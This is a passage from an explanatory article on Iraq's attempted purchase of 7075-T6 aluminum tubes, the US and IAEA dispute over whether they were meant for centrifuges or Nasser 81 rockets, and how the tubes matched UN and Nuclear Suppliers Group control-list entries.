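# Iraq's aluminum tubes and disputes over whether an item matches a controlled list entry

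## The tubes, the agencies and the dates

Between 2000 and early 2003, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes abroad. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and most other US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq meant to use them in gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. The US judgment that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program rested chiefly on the tubes, and that judgment was central to the public case for the invasion of March 2003. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

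The tubes were a dual-use item, meaning they had both a controlled use and an ordinary one. Export controls and arms inspections rely on lists of such items, which often describe an object by measurable properties such as its diameter or strength. People can still disagree about whether an object matches an entry and about what its holder will do with it. Both disagreements can also arise over the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, because the United States controls their export partly by computing speed.

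### The order and the seizure

The buyer was Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, the state organization that produced and procured arms. In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, David Albright (2003) reconstructed the purchase from interviews with the merchants and the findings of IAEA inspectors. Albright had worked with those inspectors in the 1990s and had publicly disputed the centrifuge claim since September 2002. By his account, the Commission wanted 60,000 tubes to revive production of a short-range ground-to-ground rocket. In 2000 it secretly approached a private trader in Baghdad, Ahmed al Barak, who received about $900,000, or $15 a tube.

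Each tube was to be 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in outer diameter, with a wall 3.3 millimeters thick, which leaves a bore of 74.4 millimeters. The material was 7075-T6 aluminum, an alloy that is very strong and hard but difficult to weld and prone to corrosion in damp air. T6 refers to the heat treatment. Few aluminum companies have presses that can extrude this alloy into tube. Iraq also wanted the tubes anodized, a process that thickens the metal's own oxide layer to protect the surface. The order did not specify a finish for the inner surface, and the first tubes came out rough inside.

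Barak turned to companies in Jordan. One of them, the Atlantic Trading and Communications Corporation (AT&C) in Amman, belonged to Bashir Ibrahim, an Iraqi who had been involved with the Military Industrialization Commission for twenty years before leaving Iraq. Ibrahim told Albright that he looked for a manufacturer on the internet. A company in Bahrain could not extrude the alloy, and Russian firms wanted up to $37 a tube. He settled on International Aluminum Supply, an Australian firm under Garry Cordukes with ownership ties to Kam Kiu, a Chinese aluminum mill near Hong Kong.

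Kam Kiu did not make 81-millimeter tubes. Cordukes sent samples 70 millimeters across, the standard size for US and Canadian rockets in NATO, but AT&C insisted on 81, and the mill agreed to make them. AT&C also asked for a thin chromate anodization common in the aircraft industry. Kam Kiu could not produce it and applied a more ordinary one. By May 2001 the mill had finished only about 2,000 tubes.

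Western intelligence services had found the order by then. In April or early May an Australian defense official told Cordukes that the tubes might be sent on from Jordan to Iraq for military use. At a second meeting the official asked for a sample, and Cordukes brought one or two back from China and handed them over at Sydney airport. No one told him to cancel the order, and the first container left Hong Kong on 26 May 2001.

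Two or three days after the tubes left the plant, a Chinese official telephoned its director to say that the United States objected to the order and would do whatever was necessary to keep the shipment from reaching Jordan. Plant managers told Cordukes that this included military action. Kam Kiu stopped production and withheld the original bill of lading, which was needed to claim the goods on arrival.

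Cordukes also asked AT&C what the tubes were for. Ibrahim answered that a workshop in Canada would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a Canadian company sent a letter saying the same, signed by Bob Abraham. When Albright telephoned Abraham in October 2003, he found that he was talking to Ibrahim. The stated end use was therefore almost certainly false. But under sanctions, a buyer of rocket parts had as much reason to lie as a buyer of centrifuge parts, so the lie does little to show which the tubes were for.

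Jordanian authorities seized the container, with CIA officers at the scene. Participants' estimates of its contents range from 2,000 to 3,000 tubes. Albright uses the lower figure, relying on accounts from Cordukes and Ibrahim. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes in this way for any purpose, so the seizure did not depend on their intended use.

Iraq kept trying to buy tubes through a second trading company, Al Najah, which took over Barak's contract and received a further order. This brought the total to 114,000 tubes, which is why some accounts give a figure of 60,000 and others more than 100,000. Al Najah worked through an Indian company's branch in Dubai, which sought suppliers in Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey but had obtained no tubes by the end of 2002.

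### What a rotor and a motor casing do

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs in concentrated form. A gas centrifuge separates the two inside its rotor, a thin-walled cylinder with a cap at each end that spins at very high speed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) explained the process in *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), a supplement to its Military Intelligence Digest. Uranium hexafluoride, a gas, enters the rotor, and the spin forces it into a thin layer along the wall. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect slightly closer to the wall than the lighter ones. Gas farther in therefore contains a little more uranium-235, and each machine passes this gas to the next, which enriches it slightly more. Because each centrifuge handles so little gas and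 enriches it so slightly, a plant that makes material for one or two weapons a year typically needs several thousand of them, running nearly all the time.

Separation improves with the speed of the wall, and the strength of the rotor limits that speed. In a thin spinning cylinder the stress around the wall is

σ = ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the metal and v the speed of the wall. Thickness does not appear in the formula, since a thicker wall brings more metal to carry the load and, in the same proportion, more load to carry. The top speed depends on strength divided by density, so a designer looks for a material that is strong for its weight. For the aluminum of the Iraqi tubes, Albright puts the limit near 400 meters per second. A rotor 81 millimeters across would reach that speed at roughly 94,000 revolutions per minute, and only in a vacuum.

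The motor casing of a rocket is the tube that holds the propellant. Engineers also call it the rocket body or the combustion chamber. As the solid propellant burns, it fills the casing with hot gas at high pressure, and the gas drives the rocket forward as it rushes out of a nozzle at the rear. The casing must hold that pressure without bursting or swelling. For a thin tube the stress around the wall is

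σ = pr/t,

where p is the gas pressure, r the radius and t the wall thickness. Here a thicker wall does lower the stress, but it also adds dead weight, which costs the rocket speed and range. A stronger alloy lets the designer keep the wall thin. The surface needs protection too: Albright notes that even a small pit of corrosion can make a motor fail and kill the person who launches it.

Iraq had such a rocket, the Nasser 81. It had copied the design from the Medusa, an Italian helicopter rocket, and planned to fire its version from 48-tube launchers on the ground. Strength and low weight suited both disputed uses, so the choice of alloy alone could not show which one Iraq intended.

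### The agencies and their positions

In 2005 a US presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, reported on the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons. It had access to the agencies' classified papers, and its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, sets out where each agency stood on the tubes. Six bodies matter most.

| Body | Expertise | Position before the war |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Weapons analysts, among them a former engineer of the US centrifuge program | The tubes were most likely for centrifuges and gave "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment program |
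| DIA | The Pentagon's intelligence agency | The specifications matched earlier Iraqi rotor designs; rockets were possible but less likely |
| National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) | The US Army's specialists in conventional weapons | The tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies, and a rocket use was very improbable |
| Department of Energy (DOE) | The government's main store of nuclear knowledge, with national laboratories that had worked on centrifuges | Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but they suited that use badly and were more likely for the Nasser 81 |
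| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | Foreign-policy analysts, who relied on DOE for the engineering | The tubes were more likely for rockets |
| IAEA | Inspectors with years of experience in Iraq and with centrifuge builders on staff | The tubes were usable in a centrifuge but not directly suited to one; rockets were the likely purpose |

DOE's centrifuge specialists doubted that anyone would choose the tubes for centrifuges, and NGIC's rocket specialists doubted that anyone would choose them for rockets. These two bodies had the strongest claim to technical authority in the US government, but Iraq was paying for the tubes, so at least one of them had to be wrong about what an Iraqi engineer would choose. The CIA became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the Army's own experts at NGIC considered them wrong for rockets, the competing explanation.

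All the agencies accepted that the tubes could serve as rotors after some modification, but they disagreed over whether Iraq intended to use them that way. That distinction was easy to lose in summaries, and the WMD Commission found that agreement on capability led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that the program had restarted.

A rather small number of people shaped the agencies' positions, and the CIA's case owed much to one analyst, whom the press called Joe. He had worked at Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory in Tennessee, until the government cancelled its centrifuge program in 1985. In July 2001 he presented his analysis to the IAEA in Vienna. Some of the experts there had spent years at Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, and had built and run centrifuges with aluminum rotors in the 1970s, whereas Joe's experience was with a very different machine. The experts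 told him at length why they thought he was wrong. Albright maintains that nearly all the centrifuge experts who studied the case, in the United States and abroad, came to reject the CIA's view. The CIA's press office refused to discuss the tubes with him, so he heard far more from critics of that view than from its defenders, and his estimate is probably biased toward the critics.

### Outline of dates

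- March 2001: US agencies received reports that Iraq was seeking tubes of 7075-T6 aluminum. On 11 April DOE analysts noted that the small diameter would cause problems in a centrifuge.
- 26 May 2001: The first container left Hong Kong for Jordan, where the authorities later seized it.
- 30 November 2001: The DIA told its readers that Iraq, if it obtained most of the tubes, could build a working set of centrifuges in five to seven years.
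- 8 September 2002: *The New York Times* carried the centrifuge claim on its front page, and Vice President Dick Cheney and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice repeated it on television the same day. President George W. Bush took it to the UN General Assembly on 12 September.
- October 2002: The intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their joint written judgment, on Iraq's weapons. Most of them endorsed the centrifuge explanation; DOE and INR dissented.
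- 27 November 2002: Inspectors resumed work in Iraq after an absence of four years, as the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records.
- 27 January 2003: Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with rocket production. The inquiry continued.
- 5 February 2003: Secretary of State Colin Powell argued the centrifuge case before the Security Council. Nine days later the IAEA was still examining that possibility and had asked Iraq to explain its tight specifications.
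- 7 March 2003: In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.
- 17 March 2003: Inspections ended, and the invasion began within days.
- May 2003: Washington created the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) to search for banned weapons. The CIA's director recruited David Kay, a former IAEA inspector, as his special adviser on the search.
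- 30 September 2004: The ISG issued its report, which Charles Duelfer, by then the special adviser, presented to a Senate committee on 6 October, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. On the tubes, the ISG concluded that Iraq's effort to produce 81-millimeter rockets best explained the purchases.

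## Did the tubes match an entry on the control lists?

The agencies disagreed about what Iraq wanted the tubes for. The public debate seldom separated that question from whether the tubes matched an entry on a control list and whether Iraq broke a rule by ordering them. Measurements and a tensile test can settle whether the tubes matched an entry, but whether Iraq broke a rule depends on the rules that applied to it at the time. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs, centrifuge programs" (quoted by Albright). Anyone who accepted that claim could easily assume that Iraq wanted the tubes for a nuclear weapons program and had broken a rule by ordering them.

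The tubes matched the entry for high-strength aluminum tube regardless of their intended use, but they matched the entry for centrifuge rotor tubes only if Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The purchase broke United Nations rules either way.

### The lists in force

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which forbade Iraq to acquire nuclear weapons or the components and facilities for making them. Later that year, Resolution 707 also barred peaceful nuclear work, apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. The IAEA wrote a plan for monitoring Iraq's compliance, and the Council approved it in Resolution 715. Annex 3 of the plan was a declaration list, which is a list of items that a state must report to a verifying body if it holds, makes or transfers them. According to the UN's *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, both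 Iraq and the exporting supplier's government had to give notice of a sale. An asterisk in the annex marked the items that Iraq could not have at all.

The IAEA revised this annex while Iraq was looking for tubes. When the first container left Hong Kong in May 2001, the 1995 edition was in force. An index to the 1995 UN lists, *Alphabetic Item Descriptions and Their Corresponding Commodity Designator Codes*, gives aluminum alloys as item 3 of the annex, without an asterisk, and marks centrifuge bearings, baffles and housings with one. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (2001), in *Lettre datée du 4 juin 2001*, sent the Council a new edition. Aluminum alloys moved up to item 2, still without an asterisk, while centrifuge parts stayed at item 22 and kept theirs. Annan (2001), in *Letter dated 23 August 2001 from the Secretary-General*, said the new edition would take effect on 1 September 2001,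 so it applied to Iraq's later attempts to buy tubes, which were still going on a year afterwards.

In May 2002 the Council adopted the Goods Review List in Resolution 1409 to identify which contracts with Iraq needed closer review. Cunningham (2002) had sent the Council the text on behalf of the US mission in *Letter dated 3 May 2002 from the Deputy Permanent Representative*. The list is more than 300 pages long and has chemical, biological, missile, nuclear and conventional sections. The wording quoted below comes from the nuclear section, which carries over the revised Annex 3 with the same item numbers.

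Both UN lists drew on those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of exporting states that agree on common export controls. Footnotes in the UN text cite the March 2000 editions of two NSG lists, one for items made only for nuclear work and one for dual-use items. High-strength aluminum tube is on the dual-use list and rotor tubes are on the nuclear list, with the same thresholds as in the UN text.

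Unlike the UN's controls, the NSG's put the duty on the exporting government, which decides whether to license a sale. The buyer has no duty to report what it holds. Each member also has to write the lists into its own law. For example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security amended its nuclear entries under the NSG heading on 29 August 2002, in *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). China, where the mill stood, did not join the group until 2004.

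The rotor-tube entry, but not the aluminum entry, also appears in an annex to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards provide. A country bound only by the protocol could therefore hold a hundred thousand such tubes for rockets without having to report them to the inspectors. Iraq had no Additional Protocol in force, but the UN plan required much more of it than the protocol would have.

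### What the two entries cover

The aluminum entry depends only on measured parameters, properties that an inspector can check on the object itself. Unlike some other entries, it has no purpose clause, wording that makes an entry depend on what someone designed, prepared or marketed the item for. It covers alloys "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength of 460 megapascals (MPa) or more at 20 °C, in the form of tubes or solid cylinders "with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm." Ultimate tensile strength is the highest stress a metal withstands when a machine pulls it apart.

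A technical note extends "capable of" to alloys both before and after heat treatment. Without it, a buyer could have ordered soft tubes below the strength threshold and hardened them after delivery. The entry also covers solid cylinders, which a buyer could otherwise have imported and made into tubes. According to Albright, after the seizure in Jordan, Iraq asked Bashir Ibrahim about an extrusion machine and aluminum billets so that it could make the tubes itself. Ibrahim declined. Round billets of the same alloy would have fallen under the same entry as the finished tubes if they were thicker than 75 millimeters.

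The rotor-tube entry, item 22.1(b), covers "especially designed or prepared thin-walled cylinders" with walls 12 millimeters thick or less and a diameter between 75 and 400 millimeters. The cylinder must also be made of one of the materials suited to centrifuge rotors. For aluminum alloys, the strength threshold is again 460 MPa.

The table compares the tubes with both entries. Its strength figure is the usual engineering value for 7075-T6, not a measurement of the seized tubes.

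| Property | Iraqi tubes | High-strength aluminum (item 2) | Rotor tubes (item 22.1(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength | About 570 MPa | 460 MPa or more: met | 460 MPa or more: met |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | More than 75 mm: met | Between 75 and 400 mm: met |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | No limit | 12 mm or less: met |
| Length | 900 mm | No limit | No limit |
| Purpose | In dispute | No purpose clause | "Especially designed or prepared": met only if the tubes were for centrifuges |
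| Consequence of a match | | Reporting, IAEA approval and monitoring | Prohibition |

The tubes clearly matched the aluminum entry. Their strength exceeded the threshold by almost a quarter and their diameter by 6 millimeters. The entry does not cover the finish, the packing or the tightness of the specifications, which the centrifuge and rocket experts argued over. A customs officer could have checked the tubes knowing only their diameter and alloy, but he would have had to look up the alloy's strength because the entry names no alloys.

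The match did depend on a choice of size that had no obvious connection to centrifuges. Tubes of the 70-millimeter NATO size that Garry Cordukes first offered, made of the same alloy for the same kind of weapon, would have fallen below the 75-millimeter threshold in both entries. Using a measured parameter makes the answer clear, but two very similar objects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

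Measured parameters can also leave room for argument when their wording is loose. The drafters specified the outside diameter for aluminum tube and, in another entry, the inside diameter for tubes of composite material. For rotor tubes they wrote only "a diameter." The Iraqi tubes had an outside diameter of 81 millimeters, which is within the range, and an inside diameter of 74.4 millimeters, which is 0.6 millimeters below the minimum. The outside diameter is the more natural reading, and nobody seems to have based an argument on the difference.

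The answer depended on the purpose clause, "especially designed or prepared," which the introduction to the nuclear section defines as "for use exclusively in nuclear activities, whether military or civilian." Rice's claim that the tubes were suited only to centrifuges was therefore close to the legal definition, whether or not she had it in mind. The tubes fell under a prohibition if she was right, but not if they were ordinary rocket casings that a skilled machinist could turn into rotors. All the US agencies agreed that the tubes could serve as rotors after modification, but that was not enough to meet the clause.

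Even proof that the tubes were meant for centrifuges might not have settled whether they matched a list entry. Because the tubes needed further work, one could argue that they were blanks and would become rotor tubes only after Iraqi workshops had finished them. One could also argue that tubes ordered to the dimensions of a rotor design were already "especially designed," even if some machining remained. The classification made little practical difference, because Resolution 687 banned a weapons program in Iraq whatever entry its raw materials fell under.

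The drafters knew that an object's purpose is not always clear from the object itself. In a note on the centrifuge's non-rotating parts, which are fairly easy to make, they wrote that a plant needs many of them, "so that quantities can provide an important indication of end use." This test would have been weak for the tubes, since an artillery rocket program also uses tens of thousands of them.

The Council's lists banned some dual-use materials regardless of their intended use. The entry for maraging steel, a very strong steel also used for centrifuge rotors, had an asterisk, a threshold of 2,050 MPa and no purpose clause. Iraq could not have imported a 900-millimeter tube of that steel for any purpose, including rockets or pulleys. Aluminum alloys did not get an asterisk, presumably because they have so many ordinary uses. Iraq could therefore import high-strength aluminum under supervision,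 which made a dispute about its use possible.

### A duty to declare, whatever the use

At the height of the public campaign, the US Department of Energy (DOE) treated whether the tubes matched a list entry as a separate question from what they were for. Its analysts judged in *Iraq* (2002), a technical intelligence note dated 13 September, that the tubes were more likely meant for rocket motor casings. But they also wrote that Iraq had to declare any stock of them, including new acquisitions, and submit it to UN and IAEA monitoring "regardless of their end use." Iraq itself had declared more than 65,000 tubes of the alloy in 1996.

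An intelligence office has no authority to interpret Security Council resolutions, and the note does not identify the entry its analysts had in mind. But the text of the aluminum entry supports the analysts' view, because it applies regardless of an item's intended use. A government could therefore justify stopping the tubes without the centrifuge theory, and accepting DOE's technical view gave it no reason to let them through.

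The note also assessed the tubes separately from Iraq's wider ambitions. The US Department of Energy judged that other indicators collectively showed an intention to revive the nuclear weapons program. Later searches found that this was wrong, but the department's analysts had not based their assessment of the tubes' purpose on that judgment.

### How Iraq could have imported the tubes lawfully

According to Albright, Iraq could have held aluminum tubing above the strength threshold only if it imported the tubes through the UN, used them for civilian or other permitted purposes, and allowed inspectors to monitor them. Iraq met none of these conditions.

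Imports through the UN had to satisfy two sets of rules. The Security Council's Sanctions Committee administered general trade sanctions, which had been in force since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and barred nearly all sales to Iraq, with exceptions for medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. In addition, the monitoring plan required the IAEA's approval for any listed item without an asterisk, along with the notices from both governments.

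From May 2002, a supplier's government submitted the contract to the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN body that handled Iraq's permitted trade. The IAEA then checked the goods against the nuclear section of the Goods Review List, while UNMOVIC, the UN's inspectors for Iraq's other banned weapons, covered those weapons. A contract with a listed item went on to the Sanctions Committee for approval or denial. When the Council first approved a draft of the list, the United Nations (2001) said the committee would receive an assessment of the risk that Iraq might divert the item to military purposes, and would learn whether anyone could monitor its end use in Iraq.

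The plan required the tubes to be monitored, but no inspectors were in Iraq while the country was ordering them. For that reason alone, even a willing committee probably could not have approved them.

Iraq was free to build the Nasser 81 rocket, because its range was far below the 150-kilometer limit that Resolution 687 set for Iraqi missiles. But paragraph 24 of the same resolution forbade other countries to sell Iraq arms or their components, and the opening page of the Goods Review List excludes military goods from the review for that reason. An application that truthfully listed the tubes as rocket casings should therefore have been refused. Only a buyer with a credible civilian use could have imported them lawfully. If the tubes were for rockets, Iraq was not seeking them for centrifuges, but the purchase would still have breached the arms embargo.

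No tubes from these orders reached Iraq, so its breach was ordering listed goods outside UN channels without giving the required notice. It had also fallen far behind with its twice-yearly declarations to the IAEA. The IAEA received the declarations for June 1998 to July 2002 in a single batch in October 2002, and an improved version explaining some of the changes in December.

These were violations of trade sanctions and reporting rules. An order for centrifuge rotors would have violated the ban on nuclear weapons work itself, a much graver breach that only evidence about the tubes' purpose could establish. Officials claimed that breach when they presented the tubes as proof of a revived program, but the match with the aluminum entry was evidence only of the sanctions and reporting violations.

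### How often reviewers met a doubtful case

The IAEA's count of its contract reviews allows a rough estimate of how often the control lists produced disputes like the one over the tubes. The agency recruited staff who knew both the technology and the trade to review contracts under Resolution 1409. They put simple humanitarian contracts on a fast track and gave complex technical ones a longer review. Between 14 May 2002 and 31 March 2003, they finished reviewing 9,965 contract communications.

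| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No items related to the review list | 8,734 | 87.6% |
| Fast-tracked | 733 | 7.4% |
| More information needed | 366 | 3.7% |
| Items related to the review list | 69 | 0.7% |
| Withdrawn after submission | 54 | 0.5% |
| Prohibited items | 9 | 0.1% |

Reviewers found a prohibited or listed item in 78 cases, or about one in 128. In another 366, they lacked the information to decide. Most of the work beyond the first check therefore came from incomplete descriptions rather than from goods identified as sensitive.

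None of these categories is a count of borderline cases. A contract with a listed item may have been a clear match, and reviewers may have requested more information only because the seller had left out a dimension or the grade of a metal. Some goods among the 8,734 may have fallen just under a threshold without causing anyone to hesitate. The unit is also a communication, not a contract, so a contract resubmitted with fuller papers could appear twice. With those reservations, contracts that either contained a sensitive item or needed more information made up about 4.5 percent of the total. Cases where reviewers had every relevant measurement and still could not agree were probably much rarer. For the contracts with dual-use items, the IAEA carried out only five assessments of what approval or denial would mean for Iraq's people, its economy and security.

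The count covers only trade that governments submitted openly, and a buyer with something to hide would have kept its orders out of that process, as Iraq did with the tubes. If the Australian firm's government had submitted the order with Ibrahim's story about flanges and pulleys for cars, the reviewers would not have needed to decide whether to believe it, because the alloy and diameter would have put the contract among those with listed items.

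## How well the tubes fitted a centrifuge and a rocket

The control lists could show that Iraq had broken the sanctions, but not what it wanted the tubes for. US analysts had no inspectors and very few informants in Iraq, so they tried to infer the purpose from the tubes themselves. They knew the dimensions and the alloy, and the seizure in Jordan gave them samples. They could compare the tubes with rockets and centrifuge rotors whose dimensions were already on record. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission described the critical facts as "known or knowable" at the time.

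A tube can suit a centrifuge and a rocket equally well, or suit neither, so a good fit with a centrifuge would not have ruled out rockets. Analysts had to compare how well the tubes fitted each use.

### The dimensions compared

Albright published the fullest comparison, and the table below uses his figures. Beams and Zippe centrifuges are two early families of machines with aluminum rotors. Jesse Beams originated the first in the United States, where engineers worked on it during the Second World War. Gernot Zippe helped develop the second in the Soviet Union after the war.

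| Object | Material | Length (mm) | Outer diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought, 2000–2002 | 7075-T6 aluminum | 900 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Tubes Iraq bought in the 1980s | 7075-T6 aluminum | 900, cut to 868 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Casing of the Medusa rocket | 7075-T6 aluminum | 868 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Beams rotor, 1940s | Duralumin, an older aluminum alloy | 1,016 | 84 | 6.4 |
| Iraq's Beams-type rotor, late 1980s | Aluminum | Under 500 | 100 | No figure |
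| Zippe rotors, 1950s | Aluminum | 280 to just under 500 | 70, 76 or 100 | About 1 |
| Iraq's later rotors, before 1991 | Maraging steel or carbon fiber | Just over 600 | About 146 | 1 or less |

The casing of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, was made of the same alloy as the tubes and had the same diameter and wall thickness. It was 32 millimeters shorter, but in the 1980s Iraq had bought tubes 900 millimeters long, cut them to 868 and machined threads into them. In 2000 it ordered raw tubes that matched the earlier ones in every listed dimension.

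The tubes only partly matched each centrifuge. The Zippe rotor closest to them in diameter, at 76 millimeters, was less than half as long, and its wall was less than a third as thick. The rotor Iraq had tested in the late 1980s was wider and much shorter than the tubes. By 1991 Iraq had moved on to machines that were nearly twice as wide as the tubes and had no aluminum in the rotor wall.

Albright's figures for the Beams rotor of the 1940s are inconsistent. He gives an outer diameter of 84 millimeters, an inner diameter of 78 and a wall thickness of 6.4, but a wall that thick would make the outer diameter about 91. If the two diameters are right, the wall was only about 3 millimeters thick, close to that of the Iraqi tubes. The Beams rotor would then have matched the tubes in cross-section better than Albright allowed, though it was still longer and made of a different alloy. He grants that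 the difference in alloy would not have mattered much.

Iraq could not have used the tubes in a centrifuge without modifying them. DOE's analysts thought that Iraqi workshops could make the necessary changes if they had the right tools, but the commission found that the changes the analysts had in mind went as far as melting the tubes down and starting again with the metal. If Iraq had left the walls at their full thickness, DOE expected the rest of the centrifuge to need "significant additional research and development." A rocket factory only had to trim and thread the tubes, as it had done for years.

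A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a match favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the match under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If Iraq wanted casings for the Nasser 81, its copy of the Medusa, it was almost certain to order tubes 81 millimeters across with walls of 3.3 millimeters. If it wanted rotors, it had many sizes to choose from, since the published Zippe designs alone ranged from 58 to 100 millimeters. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer of rotors had one chance in twenty of choosing the rocket's exact dimensions. The match would then favor the rocket by about twenty to one.

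That ratio holds only if Iraq chose the tubes' dimensions to suit their real use. A buyer who wanted to disguise a centrifuge program as a rocket program would also have chosen the rocket's dimensions, and some US analysts came to believe that Iraq had done this. But Iraq would then have had to build its centrifuges from tubes of the wrong size, and the worse the tubes suited a centrifuge, the more the disguise would have hindered the program.

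The October 2002 NIE cited information from a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had asked in late August about tubes 84 millimeters across, which would not have fitted an 81-millimeter rocket. If sound, this would have been strong evidence against the rocket, but nobody ever tied the request firmly to Iraq. The larger size was also mixed evidence for a centrifuge. It would have widened the bore by a millimeter, which helps a rotor, but it would also have thickened the wall by a millimeter, and DOE already considered the walls too thick.

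### From the Medusa to the Nasser 81

Iraq first used tubes of this size in rockets it bought finished. In 1985, by Albright's account, it bought more than 100,000 Medusa rockets from the Italian company SNIA BPD through Jordan's defense ministry. Iraqi helicopters fired most of them in the war with Iran. In 1986 the Military Industrialization Commission decided to copy the rocket and launch it from the ground. Its engineers had no drawings, so in 1987 they measured the Medusa's parts and used those measurements to set both the dimensions and the tolerances. The bore of 74.4 millimeters, an odd figure for a new design, came from the Italian rocket.

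Iraq then bought 160,000 tubes from European suppliers. It had made little progress with the rocket when the 1991 Gulf War halted the program. The tubes, which had no protective coating, lay outdoors in wooden crates at the Nassr complex north of Baghdad, and many corroded.

Accounts of this stock give different figures because they refer to different dates. Iraq declared 160,000 tubes after the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors found 66,437 in 1996, and about 50,000 remained by 1998. Albright gave the first and last figures. The US Department of Energy gave the 1996 figure, which it rounded down to "over 65,000" in the summary of the same note.

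Nearly 94,000 tubes left Iraq's inventory between the first declaration and the 1996 count. Albright attributes the decline to rocket production and spoilage but does not say how many tubes were lost to each, and there is no public breakdown. Iraq had built few rockets before the war, so corrosion probably accounts for many of the missing tubes. The IAEA later looked for signs that Iraq had diverted any of the 160,000 tubes to centrifuges and found none.

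Iraq's 1996 declaration, the full account of its missiles that it owed the UN, listed the Nasser 81 rocket as well as the tubes. DOE's analysts reported that IAEA inspectors had reviewed the case and established that the factory was producing the rocket. US agencies did not have to rely on Iraq's word in 2001 that such a rocket existed, because inspectors had seen the factory, the tubes and the rockets five years before the first container left Hong Kong.

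CIA analysts gave this record little weight because, they told the commission, the inspection reports left some doubt whether the tubes found in 1996 were made of the high-strength alloy. If the old tubes were made of a weaker metal, the rocket no longer explained why Iraq was now ordering the stronger alloy. DOE's analysts answered that Iraq had nothing to gain from falsely claiming the stronger alloy, since 7075-T6 was the metal that UN rules restricted. Neither side could test the tubes until inspectors could return to Iraq. The IAEA tested them in early February 2003, about six weeks before the invasion, and confirmed that they were 7075-T6.

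After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq revived the rocket and tried to build it from old tubes. Corroded tubes made rockets stick in the launcher, and many tubes failed when engineers filled them with water under pressure. A company named Al Raya developed a process to machine and anodize the old tubes and scrap any that showed pits under the coating, which saved fewer than 20,000. By the end of 2002, another company, Al Rasheed, had built about 13,000 rockets and had about 7,000 good tubes left, less than a year's supply at some 10,000 rockets a year. Iraq ordered more tubes of the same kind because its stock was running out.

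US analysts knew little of this shortage before the inspectors returned. They did know about the rocket, the old stock and the dimensions, all of which DOE had described in a technical note in August 2001. In September 2002, another DOE note cited reports that someone was pressure-testing the tubes. Engineers routinely test motor casings this way, whereas makers of rotors would run a series of other tests on the material, including spin tests. The reports of pressure-testing were therefore better evidence than the alloy, since both uses needed a strong metal but only the rocket involved that test.

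### The argument that Iraq would build what it could

The CIA's analysts based their argument on Iraq's limited options and did not claim that the tubes were ideal for a centrifuge. The advanced centrifuges that Iraq had developed before 1991 with help from German engineers needed rotors of maraging steel or carbon fiber, which it could not make itself. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without extensive foreign help were older designs with aluminum rotors. Analysts at the CIA's center for weapons intelligence, known as WINPAC, told the commission that a country in that position would build what it could, even if the result was far from the best design.

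The DIA had taken a similar line in its digest supplement of November 2001. It acknowledged that Iraq's centrifuge work between 1986 and 1991 had concentrated on more sophisticated rotors than aluminum tubes, but maintained that Iraq wanted highly enriched uranium whatever the level of technology. This view was not unreasonable, because US agencies had discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had been pursuing a much wider range of enrichment methods than they had suspected. They therefore had reason to distrust any argument that an Iraqi engineer would surely have chosen the most efficient one.

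In the NIE, the agencies that favored the centrifuge also called the tubes' dimensions "similar" to those of Iraq's Beams-type machine and said that they "nearly matched" a Zippe design. The main difficulty with the comparison was wall thickness. WINPAC's analysts said that Iraq had worked on a Beams rotor with walls more than 3 millimeters thick and had built another machine with walls above 6 millimeters. The unclassified report on Zippe's work gives no wall thickness, but the analysts calculated from its other figures that anything between 1.0 and 2.8 millimeters was possible, a range that is entirely below the thickness of the tubes' walls.

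DOE's specialists rejected the comparison with the Beams machine because nobody had made that design work at scale. Beams himself never got it beyond a pilot plant. According to Albright, Iraq ran two experimental machines of this type, never put uranium gas into either, and abandoned the design in 1989. Iraq did have experience with aluminum rotors, as the CIA said, but it gave them up before enriching any uranium with them. DOE expected a revived program to return to the advanced machines, which Iraq had shown it could build.

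DOE's position was weaker on Zippe's design. Its specialists insisted that the best version needed a wall no thicker than a figure that remains classified. The intelligence officer responsible for nuclear questions in the NIE told the commission that DOE had later conceded that Zippe built at least one rotor with a thicker wall. DOE denied conceding this. But one of its analysts accepted that the published report, probably the only account of the design available to Iraq, did not specify the thickness. DOE therefore could not show that an Iraqi engineer with only that report would have known of the limit.

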